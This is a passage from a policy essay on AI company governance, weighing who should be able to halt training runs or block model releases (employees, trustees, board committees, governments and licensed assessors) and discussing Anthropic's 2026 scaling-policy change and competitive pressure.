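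Defenders of such bodies can reply that independence always has this drawback, and that judges are hard to remove too. But judges apply published laws, and higher courts can reverse them. Trustees therefore seem better suited to slower decisions, such as choosing the members of a safety committee and approving its outside reviewers, than to ruling on an imminent launch. This role makes their influence less direct. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, has pointed out that directors elected by the trust still owe duties to shareholders, so they may feel less free to refuse than the trustees who chose them.

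### On-call staff and other employees

The engineer watching a training run is often the first to see something wrong, and she can stop the run within minutes. She is accountable because the system logs what she does. She has much less independence and job security than a trustee, but she also needs less, because her stop may last only a few hours and other people decide what happens next.

It makes sense to let any qualified employee stop a run but not block a launch. "Qualified" should mean roughly what it means for a nuclear crew, that the person can recognise a wrong act. With so many people able to stop a run, one of them might be careless, angry with a manager or secretly working for a competitor. A hostile employee could halt the company's largest run the week before a rival's launch. But if the company can restart the run quickly with two signatures, each stop wastes only a few hours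 and is recorded under the employee's name. The same employee could do far more damage with a veto over releases, which might hold up a product for weeks.

An employee who opposes a launch needs a way to reach someone who can block it. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire her. They suggest that an ethics board could take her report to the directors. A safety committee could also do this, and could be required to answer her in writing before the release.

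### Governments and licensed assessors

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the American government should be able to block a model's release. He thinks detailed rules would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that it was right to require only openness about safety tests. By 2026 he considered the dangers concrete, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Governments regulate the safety of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are also valuable but can kill many people if badly made. Amodei wants AI rules modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

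Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or withdraw a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

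OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also announced support for two California bills on outside assessment. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. OpenAI would prefer federal assessment rules. Lehane does not explicitly ask for a government power to block a particular release, which is central to Amodei's proposal.

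Governments and licensed assessors have different strengths. A developer can't dismiss a government, and a government can hold back every company in its territory at once. Courts and voters can hold it to account, if slowly. But Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. An assessor who has tested the model can supply some of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes further and proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. These evaluators could see how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. They don't need a veto as long as their findings go to someone who has one.

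The United States has already tried something close to a government veto. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the department cited national security and demanded that Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company's other models stayed available. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified.

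The episode shows that governments are not always too slow, since customers lost access within hours. It also illustrates the best argument against a government veto, that officials may use it arbitrarily. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A rule about nationality was also a clumsy response to a cybersecurity flaw, and it cut off American customers who were not its target. A government with this power could delay its critics' products while approving those of its allies.

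Amodei's limits would help with this. An order should name one of the listed dangers, rest on an assessor's written findings and expire after a few weeks unless officials renew it with evidence. The company should be able to challenge it quickly in court. None of this would stop a government willing to ignore its own courts, but leaving the power out of the law would not stop it either, because the June order relied on existing powers.

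A company might also use government clearance as an excuse if its model later caused harm. Amodei wants to prevent this by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

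### If rivals keep going

The most common argument against stopping is that one company stopping alone may make the world less safe. It applies whoever inside the company holds the power to stop. Several developers are at a similar stage, so if a careful one stops, the others will carry on. The dangerous model will arrive almost as soon, but less careful people will have built it, and the careful company will have lost revenue, staff and influence over how the industry behaves.

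The argument holds if its premises are true, but its conclusion can change with the probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful model determines the outcome. The careful company leads, and if it carries on, the risk of disaster is 10 percent. Pausing would give it time to improve its safeguards, which would lower the risk to 6 percent if it kept its lead. If a rival overtook it, the risk would be 20 percent. If q is the probability that the pause costs the company its lead, the risk after pausing is 6 + 14q percent, so pausing is safer as long as q is below about 29 percent.

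If the rival's risk were only 12 percent, pausing would be safer unless the chance of losing the lead exceeded 67 percent. If the pause lowered the company's own risk only to 9 percent, the limit on that chance would fall to 9 percent. People who disagree about stopping often disagree about one of these three quantities. The calculation leaves out the possibility that both companies build dangerous models, in which case it matters less who comes first.

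The best evidence about how far ahead the leading developer is comes from Amodei, who estimates that the top American companies are a few months apart at most and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause of a few days is unlikely to change the order, but one of several months could.

#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has already changed its rules because of this argument. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their deployment, whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models and a Roadmap of safety improvements the company intends to make.

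Holden Karnofsky gave his own explanation of the change. He had helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its version. He is also married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

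He thought such a pause would be a mistake if Anthropic did it alone. Some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, and they would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Politicians would probably dismiss Anthropic as alarmist. He also argued that a proposal for everyone to slow down is more credible from the leader in a race than from a company that has already dropped back.

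He also argued that drastic consequences for the company make honest assessment harder, because the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold are under pressure to find that it hasn't. The threshold isn't always clear, either. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from a model was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

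Critics answered that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen careers on that basis. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal, although he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. The critics' case seems stronger, because the text said that Anthropic would pause. One of them observed that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes expensive.

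Another critic questioned the idea of a careful company that must keep up with careless ones. A company is careful only if it acts carefully, so one that matches a reckless rival's pace is no longer careful. This considerably weakens the argument from competition, because pausing for the 4-point gain in the example is the kind of care that is supposed to set the leader apart. It doesn't refute the argument, because a company could move as fast as its rivals and still have better safeguards.

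Others pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when it went public, and wanted the company to campaign much more loudly for laws that would slow everyone down. Karnofsky wrote that society can't leave these decisions to the companies, but critics complained that he buried the point in a long document.

#### A veto without an automatic rule

Karnofsky argues mainly against automatic rules, because he doubts that anyone can describe in advance when a pause would be right. He accepts that stopping alone might sometimes be right, so someone has to recognise when it is. Without an automatic rule, more depends on who that person is. An employee who wanted a pause could at least point to a sentence in the 2023 policy that required one, whereas under the new policy she has to persuade the leadership.

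His point about honesty also supports a separate veto holder. If people distort their findings because the truth would hurt the company, the company should give the judgement to someone who wouldn't be hurt by it. Removing the consequences of the findings would also make them more honest, but less useful.

Competition is a valid objection to a veto whose holder considers only the danger from the company's own model, because she might block a release that would cause less harm than the rival product customers would buy instead. The chief executive should be able to make that argument to the board committee, but only with evidence of which rival is close, how much less careful it is and how long the proposed delay would last. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed a similar safeguard in 2023, under which a company could keep going because of a dangerous rival only if it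 told its employees, board and government that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

Some stops may even encourage rivals to act more responsibly. Amodei describes recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which then took more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if the standards at the top are still far too low.

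#### Stopping together

The argument from competition is much weaker if rivals stop too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies could compare their models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

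An agreement would still need someone to check each company's figures and stop any model that passed the limit. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A government could instead impose the same limits on all its companies, but those limits wouldn't apply to foreign rivals.

Companies' voluntary offers are modest by comparison. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If AI reached dangerous levels after six more generations,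 as he assumes, the waits would add 12 weeks in total. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step. Such a short wait suggests that competition limits how much even a worried company will do without an agreement or a law.

### Matching holders to decisions

The chief executive can stop any of the activities in this table. The other holders are included so that an activity can be stopped even when the chief executive doesn't want to stop it.

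| Decision | Who else can stop it | Who must agree before it starts or resumes | What matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | On-call security staff, who can cut off anyone's access | An approver from another team | Speed, and protection against a single insider |
| A live training run | Any qualified employee on call, or the safety officer | For a restart, the head of training and a safety reviewer | Speed |
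| Internal deployment | On-call staff or the safety officer | The head of research and the safety officer | Knowledge of the model |
| Ordinary release | The safety officer, subject to appeal; the board committee; the government, for listed dangers | The chief executive, after the safety officer has given her view in writing | Independence from the chief executive |
| Irreversible release, such as publishing weights | The government, for listed dangers | The chief executive, the safety officer and the board committee, after an outside assessor has run separate tests | Nobody can undo a mistake |

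When the safety officer blocks an ordinary release, the chief executive can appeal to the board committee. The release stays blocked until the committee has heard both of them, and it should decide within a week.

Only people on call can stop a live run in time. If the chief executive is set on a release, only someone he can't overrule or replace can block it. Publishing a model's weights should require more people's consent than launching a paid service, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

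Other pairings in the table are matters of judgement. The table leaves the board committee out of internal deployment because these decisions are frequent and technical, but someone who worries mainly about losing control of a model inside the company could reasonably want the committee involved there too. OpenAI has put a different kind of barrier at this stage. Lehane reports that Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before the company could use it more widely. Letting the committee lift the officer's veto trades some safety for fewer wrongful stops. The government's role in ordinary releases depends on how much one trusts the government, and people in different countries will disagree about that.

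### Testing the arrangement

Suppose the head of safety testing in the earlier example, who wanted three more weeks to improve a filter before Tuesday's release, is now the safety officer. She objects in writing on Friday, and the chief executive appeals. If he can show the committee that a competitor is about to launch a similar model with a weaker filter, the committee might reasonably let him go ahead. He can't dismiss her or release the model while he waits for its decision.

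The chief executive might try to avoid the rule by calling the launch a "preview" or by giving the model to a few large customers first. The company should therefore count any use by outsiders as a release. He could also threaten to resign and take the staff with him. OpenAI's directors gave way to similar pressure in 2023, and no written rule can guarantee that a committee would resist it. At a company whose chief executive controls the board, an appeal to the board is worthless, and only the government could block the launch against his wishes.

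A misinformed committee is harder to guard against. Suppose the filter fails in Korean, as in the earlier example, and neither the safety officer nor the committee knows. The table doesn't require an outside assessor for an ordinary release, so the model will probably go on sale. Staff on call can withdraw it when they notice Korean-speaking users getting dangerous answers, but some harm will already have happened. If the company were publishing the weights, the assessor's separate tests might have found the fault before release.

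Suppose instead that the safety officer blocks every ordinary release. Each time, the chief executive appeals and the committee lifts the veto within a week. Five needless vetoes would delay the company's releases by about five weeks in total, and her written reasons for them would give the board good grounds to remove her. An employee who keeps halting training runs would cause even less delay.

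A committee that blocks everything would do more damage, because nobody inside the company can overrule it. Whoever appoints its members, such as a body of trustees, would have to replace them, which might take months. If the government blocks everything, the company would have to wait for the orders to expire or challenge them in court. A veto on publishing weights can't be appealed, so one stubborn veto holder could prevent publication indefinitely. The developer could still sell access to the model, but researchers and volunteers who need their own copy wouldn't get one.
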